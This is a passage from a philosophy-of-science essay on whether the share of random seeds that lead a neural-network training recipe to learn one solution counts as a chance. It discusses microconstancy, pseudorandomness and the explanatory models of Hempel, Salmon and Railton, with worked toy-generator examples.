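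### Wheels that forget how they were spun

If the generator contributes no chance, the weight each seed receives must come from elsewhere. People choose seeds for various reasons, and nobody knows how often each one is used. The method of arbitrary functions, which Bradley mentions, is an attempt to show that these frequencies hardly matter. Johannes von Kries worked on it before Poincaré did, and Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s.

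In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens uses the example of a wheel with equal red and black sections and a fixed pointer. The initial speed is assumed to determine where the wheel stops. A slightly faster spin takes it one section further, so narrow bands of speeds that give red alternate with narrow bands that give black. In any small range of speeds that contains several bands, half the speeds give red. Strevens calls this property microconstancy and the constant proportion the strike ratio.

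Now let the speeds have any probability distribution whose density is nearly flat across each small range. Divide the scale into such ranges, with widths w₁, w₂ and so on, and let h_j be the height of the density on range j. If a proportion p of every range gives red, then

P(red) ≈ Σ h_j · p · w_j = p · Σ h_j · w_j = p,

because the last sum is the total probability, which is 1. The heights have dropped out. A strong croupier and a weak one have quite different distributions of speed, and both get red half the time. The argument fails for a croupier so precise that she can aim at the red bands, because her density would rise and fall within each small range.

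A toy generator shows the same thing with whole numbers. It has 16 seeds, 0 to 15, and turns seed x into the remainder of 5x + 3 after division by 16. Say that the run learns A if the output is below 5. In order of seed, the outputs are

3, 8, 13, 2, 7, 12, 1, 6, 11, 0, 5, 10, 15, 4, 9, 14.

The output climbs by 5 from one seed to the next and drops back whenever it would pass 15. Across the 16 seeds it makes five climbs, each starting with an output below 5. So seeds 0, 3, 6, 9 and 13 lead to A, and they are spaced almost evenly, like the red sections of a wheel.

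| How people choose seeds | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| All 16 equally | 5/16, or 31% |
| Only 0 to 7, equally | 3/8, or 38% |
| Only 8 to 15, equally | 2/8, or 25% |
| Weights falling steadily from 16 for seed 0 to 1 for seed 15 | 49/136, or 36% |
| Weights rising steadily from 1 for seed 0 to 16 for seed 15 | 36/136, or 26% |
| Only multiples of 3, equally | 4/6, or 67% |

Smooth preferences among seeds change the probability of A by a few points, while a preference for multiples of 3 more than doubles it. With only 16 seeds, the bands are too wide to reduce these effects further. If there are 65,536 seeds instead, and the rule stays the same except for the new modulus, with the lowest 5/16 of outputs counting as A, one step still gives five climbs, each about 13,000 seeds long. But if the program feeds the output back into the rule, each step multiplies the number of climbs by 5, so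 five steps give 3,125 climbs, each about 21 seeds long. A preference among seeds then has almost no effect unless it varies noticeably within 21 neighbouring seeds.

Hopf made the corresponding point that the faster a wheel spins, the narrower the bands become, and in the limit any distribution with a density gives the same probabilities. Strevens objects that what would happen at speeds nobody reaches is irrelevant to real spins. A program can avoid this objection because it can actually run the extra steps.

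### What the mixing makes objective

The method needs a distribution over starting states, as well as deterministic rules, to yield probabilities. Strevens admits this and tries to meet the need with actual frequencies. On his provisional definition, red has a probability equal to the strike ratio if the wheel is microconstant and the speeds in nearly all long series of actual spins are smoothly distributed. The frequencies only have to be smooth, because the physics of the wheel sets the value of the probability.

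Strevens points out that frequencies can be flukes. He imagines an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls from which, by luck, 90% of 10,000 draws are red. Someone who identifies probability with actual frequency has to say that the probability of red was 90%. Strevens's test is to consider what would have happened in further draws. Another 500 would probably have been about half red, so the 90% was an accident. A genuine probability has to pass this test, but the test would be circular if "probably" relied on the probability being defined. Strevens therefore reads "probably" as "in nearly all of the closest possible situations", and then needs a way to measure "nearly all".

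If the researchers had run R with 500 further seeds, about 30% would very likely have learned A, because in nearly all sets of 500 seeds about 30% belong to S_A. For seeds, this argument requires only counting, and it assumes nothing about probability except that each set counts once. Strevens's approach also handles the case that was a problem for the best-system account, in which 90% of all seeds lead to A but only 300 of the 1,000 tried seeds do. If the A-seeds are evenly mixed and the tried seeds are smoothly spread, his definition makes the probability 0.9, as most people would say.

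Rosenthal takes the probability of an outcome to be the proportion of initial states that lead to it, without using the frequencies. This proportion must be about the same in all but very small parts of the space of initial states. The 16-seed generator meets this condition poorly, since the proportion is 38% in one half of the seeds and 25% in the other. The version with 65,536 seeds and five steps meets it easily. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* instead takes the starting distribution from reasonable initial credences.

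De Canson thinks that proponents claim too much for the whole approach. The method is a mathematical theorem with one probability function in it, and the theorem doesn't determine what that function represents. If it represents someone's credences about initial speeds, the result is a credence about red, and if it represents frequencies, the result is a frequency. The result also doesn't depend on there being a process. De Canson compares the wheel to an urn of numbered balls in which the odd ones are white. The probability of white follows from the probabilities of the numbers without anything in the urn moving.

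The toy generator supports this criticism, since a printed table of 16 outputs would give exactly the same probabilities as the program. But nobody's beliefs affect which seeds lead to A or how evenly those seeds are mixed with the others. The stability of the 0.3 is therefore objective, but this does not show that the 0.3 is a chance.

### Whether training mixes its outcomes

Two steps could do the mixing. The generator turns a seed into initial weights and batches, and training turns these into a network. The generator alone may be enough. Suppose that training were not chaotic, and a network learned A exactly when its first initial weight lay in the top 30% of the bell curve. The initial weights that lead to A would form a single block, but the seeds that lead to A would still be scattered, because a good generator gives seeds 42 and 43 unrelated first weights. The share of seeds that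 lead to A could therefore be stable even if the outcome depended on the initial weights in a simple way.

Mixing in training itself matters when the question is about weights. If every small region of possible initial weights had about the same proportion of weights that lead to A, a moderate change in the shape of the bell curve would not change how often R learns A. But in the example with one decisive weight, shifting the curve could make A much more or less common.

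In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how sensitive training is to small changes in the weights. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, and made a small change to the copy. Then they trained both to the end with the same batches, the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic, so any difference between the final networks came from that one change. Most of their experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

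To compare two final networks with weights θ and θ′, they blended the weights in every proportion and looked for a rise in the error. With ℓ for the error on the training data, the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′).

If the barrier is near zero, the researchers take the two networks to lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low error. A high barrier means the blends are much worse than the two networks.

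At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a high barrier. The same changes gave much lower barriers when made only 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect. A slower increase in step size at the start and a wider, shallower network both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity. The divergence did not follow the textbook pattern of chaos, since neither the barriers nor the distances between weights grew exponentially.

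Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the two networks were the same except for the order of their neurons, which has no effect on what a network computes. Reordering the neurons of one to match the other did not lower the barriers. The networks' internal responses to the same images also differed, more so when the change had been early or large. So the networks probably differ in what they compute, not only in how their weights are arranged.

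None of this settles whether a tiny change can turn a run that would have learned A into one that learns B. Two networks in different basins may both follow the hierarchical rule for English questions, or both do modular addition by the same method. Microconstancy also requires more than sensitivity. Every small change to seed 42's initial weights might lead to a new basin, yet the network might use A in all of them. The local proportion of A would then be 100%, and the overall 30% would be an average over regions that differ greatly. A direct test would be to make 100 copies of those initial weights, give each a different tiny change, train them all, and count how many learn A. About 30 would suggest fine mixing, while 100 would suggest that seed 42's initial weights had some robust feature that favours A.

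The answer could well differ between recipes. Kwok and colleagues found that networks already trained on one task were far more stable when trained further on another. In some language models, however, longer initial training made later training less stable. Zhao and colleagues restarted their Qwen runs from mostly shared weights, so mixing across the whole space of initial weights could not explain why the runs split into two groups.

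### Favourite seeds

The runs need to be spread across many different seeds, but the distribution of those seeds need not be smooth. Many programmers use 0 or 42 every time, so a plot of how often each seed is used would show a few tall spikes, unlike the smooth curve of spin speeds on a wheel. Someone who only uses birthdays also has a very uneven distribution, but there is no reason why birthdays should lead to A more often than other numbers do.

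Let q_s be the share of all runs of R that use seed s. The overall frequency of A is the sum of q_s over the seeds in S_A. If S_A could be any 30% of the integers, then across all these possibilities the frequency has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about

√(0.21 · Σ q_s²),

where 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7.

| Seeds in use | Typical distance of the frequency of A from 30% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 seeds, equally often | 1.4 percentage points |
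| 0 to 4, equally often | 20 points |
| 42 for half the runs, many others for the rest | 23 points |
| Always 42 | 46 points |

Since seed 42 leads to A, a community that used it for half its runs of R would see A about 65% of the time. If seed 42 had led to B, the community would see A about 15% of the time. They could learn little about R from either figure. By Strevens's definition, a recipe that people only ever run with seed 42 has no intermediate probability of A, because the seeds in use are far from smoothly distributed. The 1,000 runs with seeds 1 to 1,000 come much closer to satisfying the definition.

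Habitually using seed 42 does less harm when the habit covers many training recipes. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so a laboratory that trains 1,000 different models with seed 42 is not favouring any particular outcome. However, the laboratory learns nothing about how much any one of those models depends on its seed.

### Pseudochance

The discussion so far has treated the generator as passing on the weight people give to seeds. One might instead think that it provides something of its own, weaker than chance but still objective. Abrams (2021), in *Pseudorandomness in Simulations and Nature*, uses the name "pseudochance" for the kind of randomness that pseudo-random generators provide. Biologists successfully simulate evolving populations with programs that use such generators, and one can argue from this success that real evolution involves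 objective probabilities. Abrams revisits that argument and concludes that evolution involves pseudochance. This is a natural conclusion, because the programs contain no stronger kind of chance, so their success can hardly show that nature needs one.

An inference from a simulation to the world can go wrong. In *Marshall Abrams's Evolution and the Machinery of Chance*, a review of Abrams's later book, Pence (2024) worries that Abrams's close attention to biologists' practice risks "confusing the model for the modelled". That worry does not arise for training, because the generator's numbers go directly into the weights and the run doesn't simulate another process that might or might not contain pseudochance.

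The book defends what Abrams calls "far-flung frequency mechanistic" probability, which Pence describes as Abrams's own version of an approach that Strevens and others have developed differently. According to Pence, Abrams thinks that the life of a single house sparrow may be too sensitive to its circumstances to support probabilities, since being two inches to the right could put her in reach of a hawk, but that a whole population in its environment is stable enough to support them. By analogy, the probability of A would belong to R together with the ways people choose seeds for it, and the run with seed 42 would correspond to a single sparrow.

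Calling the 0.3 a pseudochance therefore adds the claim that the variation comes from a mechanism anyone can inspect. But it does not provide a number for a run whose seed is given, and it leaves open how good a generator has to be.

### Numbers that no feasible test can tell from random

Cryptographers have a standard for this. A generator is good enough if no efficient algorithm can distinguish its output from truly random numbers, a definition that Eagle takes from the computer scientist Salil Vadhan. In symbols, let G(s) be the output for seed s, u a truly random sequence of the same length, and D any efficient test that answers 1 or 0. Then

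|P(D(G(s)) = 1) − P(D(u) = 1)| ≤ ε

for some negligible ε, where s is itself a truly random choice among the seeds.

Training can serve as the test. Let D carry out recipe R with a given sequence of numbers and output 1 if the network learns A. The first probability is then the share of seeds that lead to A. The second is the probability that R would lead to A if the numbers came from a quantum device, which is a chance in the strictest sense. If the generator meets the standard for tests that use as much computation as a training run, the two probabilities can hardly differ. The 30% would then match a genuine chance in a very similar experiment, so it would not be just a peculiarity of one generator.

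A pseudo-random number generator can pass ordinary statistical tests and still give incorrect results in a simulation. Science News describes a case from 1992 in which physicists found that this could happen even with "high-quality" generators that had passed a battery of such tests. Researchers can look for a similar failure in training by running the recipe with two unrelated generators and comparing how often each leads to A.

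Typical training software falls well short of the cryptographic standard. Anyone who sees 624 successive outputs of the Mersenne Twister, a very common generator, can work out its whole internal state. Any generator with a 32-bit seed also fails, since a computer can try all 4.3 billion seeds and check whether one reproduces the sequence. No one has proved that generators of the required strength exist, though cryptographers have good candidates. These weaknesses need not make the figure for R inaccurate. A generator can fail a test designed to expose it and still lead to A as often as truly random numbers would, because training is not designed to detect the generator's weaknesses.

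Whether a test is feasible depends on the available computing power, so pseudo-randomness is relative to a computing budget. It is still objective, because whether a generator is pseudo-random for a given budget does not depend on what anyone thinks. But the guarantee of pseudo-randomness covers an average over seeds, for someone who does not know which seed was used. Even the best generator does not ensure that the result is hard to predict once the seed is known. If A depended only on the first initial weight, anyone could quickly compute that weight from the seed 42 and know the outcome without training anything.

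## Statistical relevance and the explanation of improbable outcomes

Someone who knows that seed 42 leads to A may still want to know why. One possible answer is that 30% of runs learn A and this was one of them. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a figure like that can explain a single result, and especially about whether a probability must be high to explain anything.

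### Hempel's demand for high probability

Carl Hempel held that an explanation of an event is an argument showing that it was to be expected. In his main model, deductive-nomological explanation, true premises that include at least one law of nature entail that the event occurred. Salmon (1971) repeats one of Hempel's examples in *Statistical Explanation*. A crystal of rock salt turned a Bunsen flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts do this.

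Hempel added inductive-statistical explanation to cover statistical laws. For example, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. These premises make his recovery very probable but do not entail it. *Probable Explanation* (Mellor 1976) quotes Hempel's condition that the probability must be "fairly close to 1". Under this condition, penicillin could not explain Jones's recovery if it cured only a minority of patients.

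A further true premise can reverse the conclusion of an inductive argument, but not of a deductive one. Sutton (2005), in *Models of Scientific Explanation*, imagines that 90% of people infected with the malaria parasite fall ill, but only 5% of those who also carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene. John is infected and carries the gene. If he falls ill, the first figure seems to explain it, and if he stays well, the second figure seems to explain that. Hempel added the requirement of maximal specificity to exclude such pairs of explanations. If we know that a case belongs to a narrower class than the one the explanation uses, we must also know the probability of the outcome in that class, and it must equal the probability in the explanation. (He exempts classes such as "infected people who fall ill", where the probability of illness is 1 by the mathematics of probability alone.) Only the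 explanation of John's staying well meets this requirement.

On Hempel's view, a run of R that learns A has no statistical explanation, because a probability of 0.3 is far too low. A run that learns B probably has none either, since 0.7 is not close to 1.

A higher frequency would not help much. Suppose 95% of the runs of another recipe learn A, and a researcher wants to use this figure to explain why its run with seed 42 learned A. She knows the run's seed, that training is deterministic, and that this run learned A, so she can infer that 100% of runs in the narrower class with that seed learn A. That differs from 95%, so the explanation fails the requirement. At best, she could give this explanation if she did not know the seed.

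A deductive explanation is still available, because the recipe, the seed and the laws governing the machine entail the result. *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa* (Salmon, 1974) sets out Coffa's argument that, on Hempel's account, an inductive-statistical explanation is merely an imperfect deductive one. Whether or not this is fair to Hempel, it describes the 95% figure well, since the figure is used in place of a derivation from the seed that nobody has carried out.

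### Salmon's model

Wesley Salmon objected that an argument can meet all of Hempel's conditions and explain nothing. A man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills will not become pregnant, and this follows from a true generalisation about men who take the pills. But the pills are irrelevant, since men do not become pregnant anyway. Similarly, almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but the vitamin C does not explain the recovery, since almost everyone recovers that quickly without it.

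Salmon therefore replaced high probability with statistical relevance. His model works as follows.

1. Take the class of cases that the question mentions and find the probability of the outcome in it. For "Why did this run of R learn A?", the class is the runs of R and the probability is 0.3.
2. Divide the class by every factor that changes the probability. A factor C does so if P(A | R & C) differs from P(A | R).
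3. Continue until every cell is homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the probability. A division counts only if one can make it without looking at the outcome. Otherwise "runs that learned A" could always be a cell.
4. Combine any cells that have the same probability.
5. State the probability in each cell, and say which cell contains the case.

To apply this to R, suppose that its script uses the random number generator to choose between weak and strong weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight towards zero at each step. (Zhong and colleagues similarly picked a new attention rate at random for each run.) The 1,000 runs might then divide like this:

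| Weight decay | Runs | Runs that learned A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Strong | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Both | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Suppose seed 42 gives weak decay. If nothing else mattered, Salmon's explanation of why this run learned A would consist of the three percentages and the fact that it had weak decay. Citing weak decay makes the result look less probable than the original 30%.

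Salmon accepts that an explanation can lower the probability of the event it explains. He describes a game with two biased pennies that are in play equally often, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If a toss of the second penny lands heads, citing that penny lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon thinks it still explains the result. He then adds a third, fair penny. Citing it leaves the probability at 0.5 but places the toss in the right cell of the partition. Salmon denies that explanations are arguments, so he sees no reason why an explanation should make the event more credible. He regards an explanation as a collection of all the factors relevant to the event, some of which may make the event less probable.

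### One explanation for two opposite results

Suppose seed 43 also gives weak decay but leads to B. To explain that result, Salmon would give the same three percentages and the same cell. Mellor objects that nothing can explain an outcome if it would explain the opposite outcome equally well. He finds it strange that a man's smoking should explain his not getting lung cancer as well as it would have explained his getting it. Deductive explanations always avoid this problem, because true premises cannot entail both that a run learned A and that it did not.

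Richard Jeffrey, who had argued for a similar view before Salmon, accepted the consequence. He held that the same random process, with the same probabilities, explains the result of two coin tosses whether or not they include a head. The explanation only adds whether the probable or the improbable result occurred.

Salmon answers that improbable events do happen, with a definite frequency, and that calling them inexplicable would be "a peculiar prejudice". If the class is homogeneous, no other facts bear on the outcome, so the explanation leaves nothing out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates the idea with an indeterministic coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Heads and tails depend on the same facts, the bias and the toss, so someone who knows those facts seems to understand either result equally well.

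This is persuasive for a radioactive atom. Salmon imagines an alloy of uranium and lead in which a single atom decays during a certain minute. Knowing that the atom was uranium helps explain the decay, even though any given uranium atom is extremely unlikely to decay in that minute. As far as physicists know, no further fact separates the uranium atoms that decay from those that do not. But runs with weak decay are different, because a further fact separates seed 42 from seed 43. Salmon's defence covers only explanations that include everything relevant, and an explanation that cites weak decay omits the rest of what the seed determines.

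Mellor holds that we ask for an explanation when something happened that, for all we know, might not have. A deductive explanation removes the possibility that it might not have happened, and a statistical one reduces that possibility, more so the higher the probability of what happened. He therefore thinks a coin's probabilities can explain why ten tosses were not all heads, but not why they were all tails. Likewise, the 30% figure could not explain why any one run of R learned A, but it could explain why ten runs with different seeds did not all learn A, since the probability that all ten would is about six in a million.

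### Dividing the runs by seed

If we divide the 1,000 runs by seed instead, the probability of A in each cell is 1 or 0. Researchers can read the seed before training starts, so they can make this division without looking at the outcome, as Salmon requires. The class of runs of R was therefore never homogeneous, and neither were the classes of runs with weak decay and with strong decay.

Salmon proposed a measure of how far a class is from being homogeneous. Let p be the probability in the whole class, and let w_i be the probability in the homogeneous cell to which case i belongs. The degree of inhomogeneity is four times the average of (p − w_i)², which gives a scale from 0 to 1. He defined it for infinite sequences, but the calculation is the same for 1,000 runs:

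4 × (0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)²) = 4 × 0.21 = 0.84.

No class in which 30% of the cases have the outcome can score higher than 0.84. The same formula gives 0.36 for the runs with weak decay and 1 for those with strong decay, an average of 0.68. So knowing the weight decay removes 0.16 of the 0.84, or about a fifth. Salmon's example of a class that scores 1 is a series of tosses in which someone switches irregularly between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. Runs with strong decay have the same structure, because each seed can give only one result.

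Dividing by seed meets Salmon's conditions but gives a strange explanation. Cells with the same probability of the outcome have to be combined. Shalizi, a statistician who reviewed Salmon's work, describes the cells as sets of equivalent conditions, which differ only in ways irrelevant to the outcome. All the seeds that lead to A are equivalent, so they form one cell, and the rest form the other. The explanation is then that runs with seeds in the first set always learn A, other runs never do, and seed 42 is in the first set. But all we know the seeds in the first set have in common is that they lead to A.

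Salmon writes that someone with an explanation of his kind knows every relevant factor and exactly how to bet, and he asks what more anyone could want. A researcher with the list of seeds could win every bet about R, but she would probably still want to know what about the numbers produced from seed 42 leads to A.

The division also removes weight decay from the explanation. Salmon says that D screens off C from an outcome if C makes no difference to the probability once D is given, although C does not by itself give the same probability as D. A fall in a barometer reading, for example, makes a storm more probable. But once we know that the air pressure has dropped over a wide area, the reading makes no difference, so the drop in pressure screens it off. Salmon's rule is that the screened-off factor has no explanatory value. For seed 42,

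P(A | R & seed 42 & weak decay) = P(A | R & seed 42) = 1,

while P(A | R & weak decay) = 0.1. The seed therefore screens off weight decay. With the barometer, the rule removes a symptom and keeps the cause. Here it removes a cause that researchers understand fairly well and keeps a number that tells them very little.

### Whether the model can stop at the recipe

A defender of the 30% figure might hope to stop dividing before reaching the seed. Salmon's distinctions between kinds of homogeneity offer some help. He calls a class epistemically homogeneous if we know or suspect that some factor would divide it but don't know which, and practically homogeneous if we know the factor but finding its value for each case would be too much trouble. His example of practical homogeneity is an ordinary coin toss, which we could predict if we measured the initial conditions in enough detail. A run with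 an untried seed is similar, since training the model may be the only way to learn the result. Once the result for seed 42 is on record, the comparison no longer works.

In his 1971 model, Salmon requires classes that are actually homogeneous. He says that readers who find this too strict may substitute epistemic homogeneity, and he thinks no fundamental question about explanation depends on the choice. For training runs, however, the choice determines which probabilities can explain a result. If the classes must actually be homogeneous, only probabilities of 0 and 1 can appear in an explanation of this run. If epistemic homogeneity is enough, the 10% figure explains the result only until somebody connects results with seeds, even though nothing about the run has changed.

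Hempel held that a statistical explanation of a particular event is always relative to what people know at the time. According to Hanna, in *Objective Homogeneity Relativized*, one purpose of Salmon's 1984 book, *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, was to refute that claim, and Salmon developed a detailed account of objective homogeneity to do so. By then, at least, Salmon must have thought it mattered whether statistical explanations depend on what people know.

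According to Salmon, determinists think that a class is homogeneous for an outcome only if all its members have the outcome or none do. He rejects this as a general claim, citing radioactive atoms and electrons that may or may not pass through a barrier. But it is true of training with a fixed order of arithmetic. So under Salmon's model, an explanation of why a particular run learned A must include more than the recipe.

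Even if a quantum device supplied the random numbers, researchers could record each run's initial weights and data order before seeing the outcome, and those facts would still divide the runs into cells in which the outcome has probability 0 or 1. Only the class of occasions just before the device draws its numbers could be homogeneous.

Ordinary statistical science has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Salmon's own examples outside physics, such as recovery from infections and juvenile delinquency, almost certainly involve many further relevant factors. Social scientists often model such outcomes with deterministic equations whose error term stands for unmeasured causes. If Salmon's requirement is right, medical statistics hardly ever explain what happened to a particular patient.

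One can avoid this conclusion by allowing partial explanations. In a brief aside, Salmon says that citing a factor may produce a class that is only "more nearly homogeneous". Citing weight decay does this for the runs of R. But the one-fifth reduction in inhomogeneity describes all 1,000 runs together and doesn't measure how well weight decay explains the result for seed 42.

Mellor discusses a case with the same structure, in which a boy's genetic make-up at conception determines his sex, but the act of conception gives only a middling probability of a boy. Mellor thinks that something these acts have in common explains how often boys are born. Similarly, R can explain why about 30% of its runs learn A, even though each run has a complete explanation that includes its seed.

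### Whether high probabilities explain better

In terms introduced by Michael Strevens, elitists hold that only high probabilities explain, and egalitarians hold that low ones explain just as well. Strevens defends moderate elitism, the view that low probabilities explain but high ones explain better. In *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000), he argues that physicists' past and present explanations in statistical physics show that the size of a probability matters. In *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2020), Clatterbuck replies that biology is a better test. Biologists preferred theories that gave outcomes the correct probabilities, whether or not these were high.

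Both sides appeal to a supposed link between explanation and evidence. *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* (Woodward, 2025) illustrates this with the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A single toss that lands heads seems to be evidence for the hypothesis, and one that lands tails evidence against it. But if the hypothesis would explain tails just as well, and explaining a result counts in favour of a hypothesis, then tails should support it too. This seems wrong, which favours elitism. However, getting exactly 700 heads in 1,000 tosses is excellent evidence for the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis gives that count a probability of only 2.75%. If a hypothesis must explain whatever is evidence for it, then it can explain outcomes to which it gives a low probability.

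The same arithmetic applies to the 1,000 runs of R. If each run independently has a 0.3 probability of learning A, the most probable number of runs that learn A is 300, but the probability of exactly 300 is only 2.75%. The probability of a count between 270 and 330 is about 96%. An elitist would therefore say that the probability of 0.3 explains why the count was near 300 but not why it was exactly 300.

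Woodward rejects both arguments because he thinks that one thing can be evidence for another without explaining it. A thermometer's agreement with many others known to be accurate is evidence that it is reliable, but does not explain why it is reliable. Statisticians test hypotheses about probabilities without asking whether the hypotheses explain the data.

He also denies that any probability below 1, high or low, explains an individual outcome. On his view, an explanation shows what something depends on and how it would have been different if those factors had been different. Quantum mechanics explains why radium atoms have a certain probability of decaying in a given period, but not why a particular atom decayed. Applied to R, this means that weight decay explains why the frequency of A is 10% in one group and 50% in the other, but neither figure explains why the run with seed 42 learned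 A.

Woodward argues that the probability of decay does not explain the frequency of decay either, because it implies only that a certain frequency is probable. His argument applies to the count of 300 in a sample of 1,000 runs, but not to the share of all possible seeds that lead to A, because the recipe determines that share exactly.

His position is controversial for radioactive atoms, where there may be nothing else to cite, but it is easier to accept for training runs. Even an egalitarian has reason to agree with him about the run with seed 42. Egalitarians hold that low probabilities can explain outcomes as long as they are correct, and for Salmon the correct probability is the one in a homogeneous class, which is 1 for this run.

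### Salmon's turn to causes

Salmon wrote in 1971 that he would have serious misgivings about his model if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms. *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* describes how he came to explain events by the causal processes that produce them, without waiting for such an analysis. He contrasts three conceptions of explanation, in which explaining an event means showing that it had to happen, that it was to be expected, or how it fits into the patterns of causes and laws in the world. He calls the third ontic. It requires objective probabilities when the laws are statistical, but these may be "high, middling, or low". He remarks that the three conceptions fit together well under determinism and diverge only when explanations are statistical. For the run with seed 42, a full causal account would meet all three standards.

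The change also helps with the odd results of dividing runs by seed. Even in 1971, Salmon needed experiments to separate causes from other relevant factors. In one example, two actors fall ill after sharing a spoiled meal, and the theatre cancels the play. The cancellation is statistically relevant to the illness but does not explain it. To show this, Salmon imagines interfering with the cancellation, for instance by sending on substitutes so that the play goes ahead despite the illness.

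Researchers can interfere with a training run in the same way. They could save every number the generator produced from seed 42 and feed those numbers into a run labelled seed 43, which would then learn A. Or they could keep the label 42 and use a different generator, and the network might well learn B. These experiments would show that the seed matters only through the numbers it produces. They could also keep all the other numbers from seed 42 and switch the weight decay from weak to strong. If the network then learned B, weak decay would be one of the causes of A in this run, even though A is less common among runs with weak decay.

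## Railton's explanation by chance mechanism

Salmon came to explain events by the causal processes that produce them. Peter Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, had already combined a similar idea with Hempel's method of deducing events from laws. But Railton deduces only the probability of an event, and he also asks for an account of the mechanism that gives the event this probability.

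### The five lines

Railton asks for a mechanism because people can know a true law and still not understand why something happens. The rule that the weather turns bad whenever the barometer falls is good enough for a forecast, but it doesn't explain why the weather turns bad. Railton thinks even the drop in air pressure is a poor explanation until someone describes how falling pressure changes the weather.

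His main example is a uranium-238 nucleus, u, that emits an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons bound together) during a short interval. The explanation has five lines.

1. **Mechanism.** The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high. Classical physics does not allow the particle to escape. Quantum mechanics gives it a small probability of being outside the barrier, from which physicists derive λ, the probability of escape per unit of time.
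2. **Law.** Every uranium-238 nucleus has probability 1 − e^(−λt) of emitting an alpha particle in any interval of length t, unless outside radiation disturbs it.
3. **Conditions.** u was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no outside radiation disturbed it.
4. **Deduced probability.** So u had probability 1 − e^(−λt) of emitting an alpha particle in this interval.
5. **Addendum.** u did emit one.

In general, let F be the set-up, G the outcome and e the particular case. Lines 2 to 5 then read:

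for every x and t, if x is F at t, then Prob(x is G at t) = p;
e is F at t₀;
so Prob(e is G at t₀) = p;
(e is G at t₀).

Line 4 follows by ordinary logic because line 2 assigns a probability to each nucleus separately. If line 2 gave only the share of nuclei that decay in a large sample, nothing would follow about u.

Line 5 is in brackets because it doesn't follow from the others. Railton sees no fault in this, since a decay that followed from laws and earlier facts would not have happened by chance. The other lines show only why u had a certain probability of decaying. Line 5 adds that u did decay, so the decay can serve as a premise in explaining something else, such as a mark on a nearby photographic plate. Railton therefore regards explanations as accounts that contain arguments, rather than simply as arguments.

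### Why a tiny probability is no defect

The mean life of a uranium-238 nucleus is 6.5 billion years, so the probability that it decays in a given minute is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Under Hempel's requirement of high probability, such a decay has no explanation. A milligram of uranium contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ nuclei, and roughly 740 of them decay every minute. It would be odd if physicists could calculate this rate from the structure of the nucleus and still had no explanation for any of the 740 decays.

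Railton says his explanation shows why the decay "improbably took place, which is how it did". It does not show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it, because neither is true. He also imagines a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black. Hempel could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. He also couldn't explain why it landed on a particular red stop, although it has to land on one of them to stop on red.

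Like Salmon, Railton allows an explanation to cite something that made the event less probable. His example in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton 1981) is a healthy milkweed plant with a 0.9999 probability of surviving the next 24 hours. A dose of herbicide lowers that probability to 0.05. If the plant survives anyway, the explanation includes the spraying, because the plant's actual chance of survival was the 0.05 it had after being sprayed. Railton would not call the spraying a cause of its survival.

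Railton's model does not explain why u decayed when an identical nucleus beside it did not. People often want an explanation to answer contrastive questions like this one, but Railton thinks his model should not, because if there were a reason for the difference, the decay would not have been a matter of chance.

Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, also expect some contrastive questions about chance to have no answer. But they hold that the set-up explains the outcome, and that the probability explains why the set-up can do so, not the outcome itself. So u decayed because it was a uranium nucleus, and the chance of decay explains why being a uranium nucleus explains the decay. They call this a partial explanation, since being uranium does not guarantee decay, and they hold that no further events could complete it. The recipe R likewise only partially explains why the run with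 seed 42 learned A, but adding the seed completes that explanation.

### Only irreducible chance

The premises of Railton's explanation must be true, and line 2, "Every F has probability p of being G", is false if the Fs divide into kinds with different physical probabilities. About 23% of the alpha particles from uranium-238 have an energy of 4.13 million electronvolts, and the rest have 4.18. According to nuclear theory, nothing about a nucleus beforehand determines which it will emit. Railton imagines instead that there are two permanent types of nucleus, each able to emit particles of only one energy and each with its own decay rate. The single figure λ would still predict how fast large samples decay, but it would not be the correct probability for any nucleus. Railton would therefore reject the original explanation as false, whereas Hempel would reject it as not specific enough.

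The seeds of R divide its runs in the same way. The statement "Every run of R has probability 0.3 of learning A" predicts the results of large samples well. But once a run has its seed, its physical probability of learning A is practically 1 or 0, so the statement isn't true of any run.

A pattern in the results does not always show such a division. Railton describes an indeterministic coin that, over a long series, lands heads on every even-numbered toss and no others. As long as the physical set-up is the same each time, he would still give heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss and treat the pattern as an extraordinary coincidence. Repeating the run would confirm that the link between seed 42 and A is not a coincidence.

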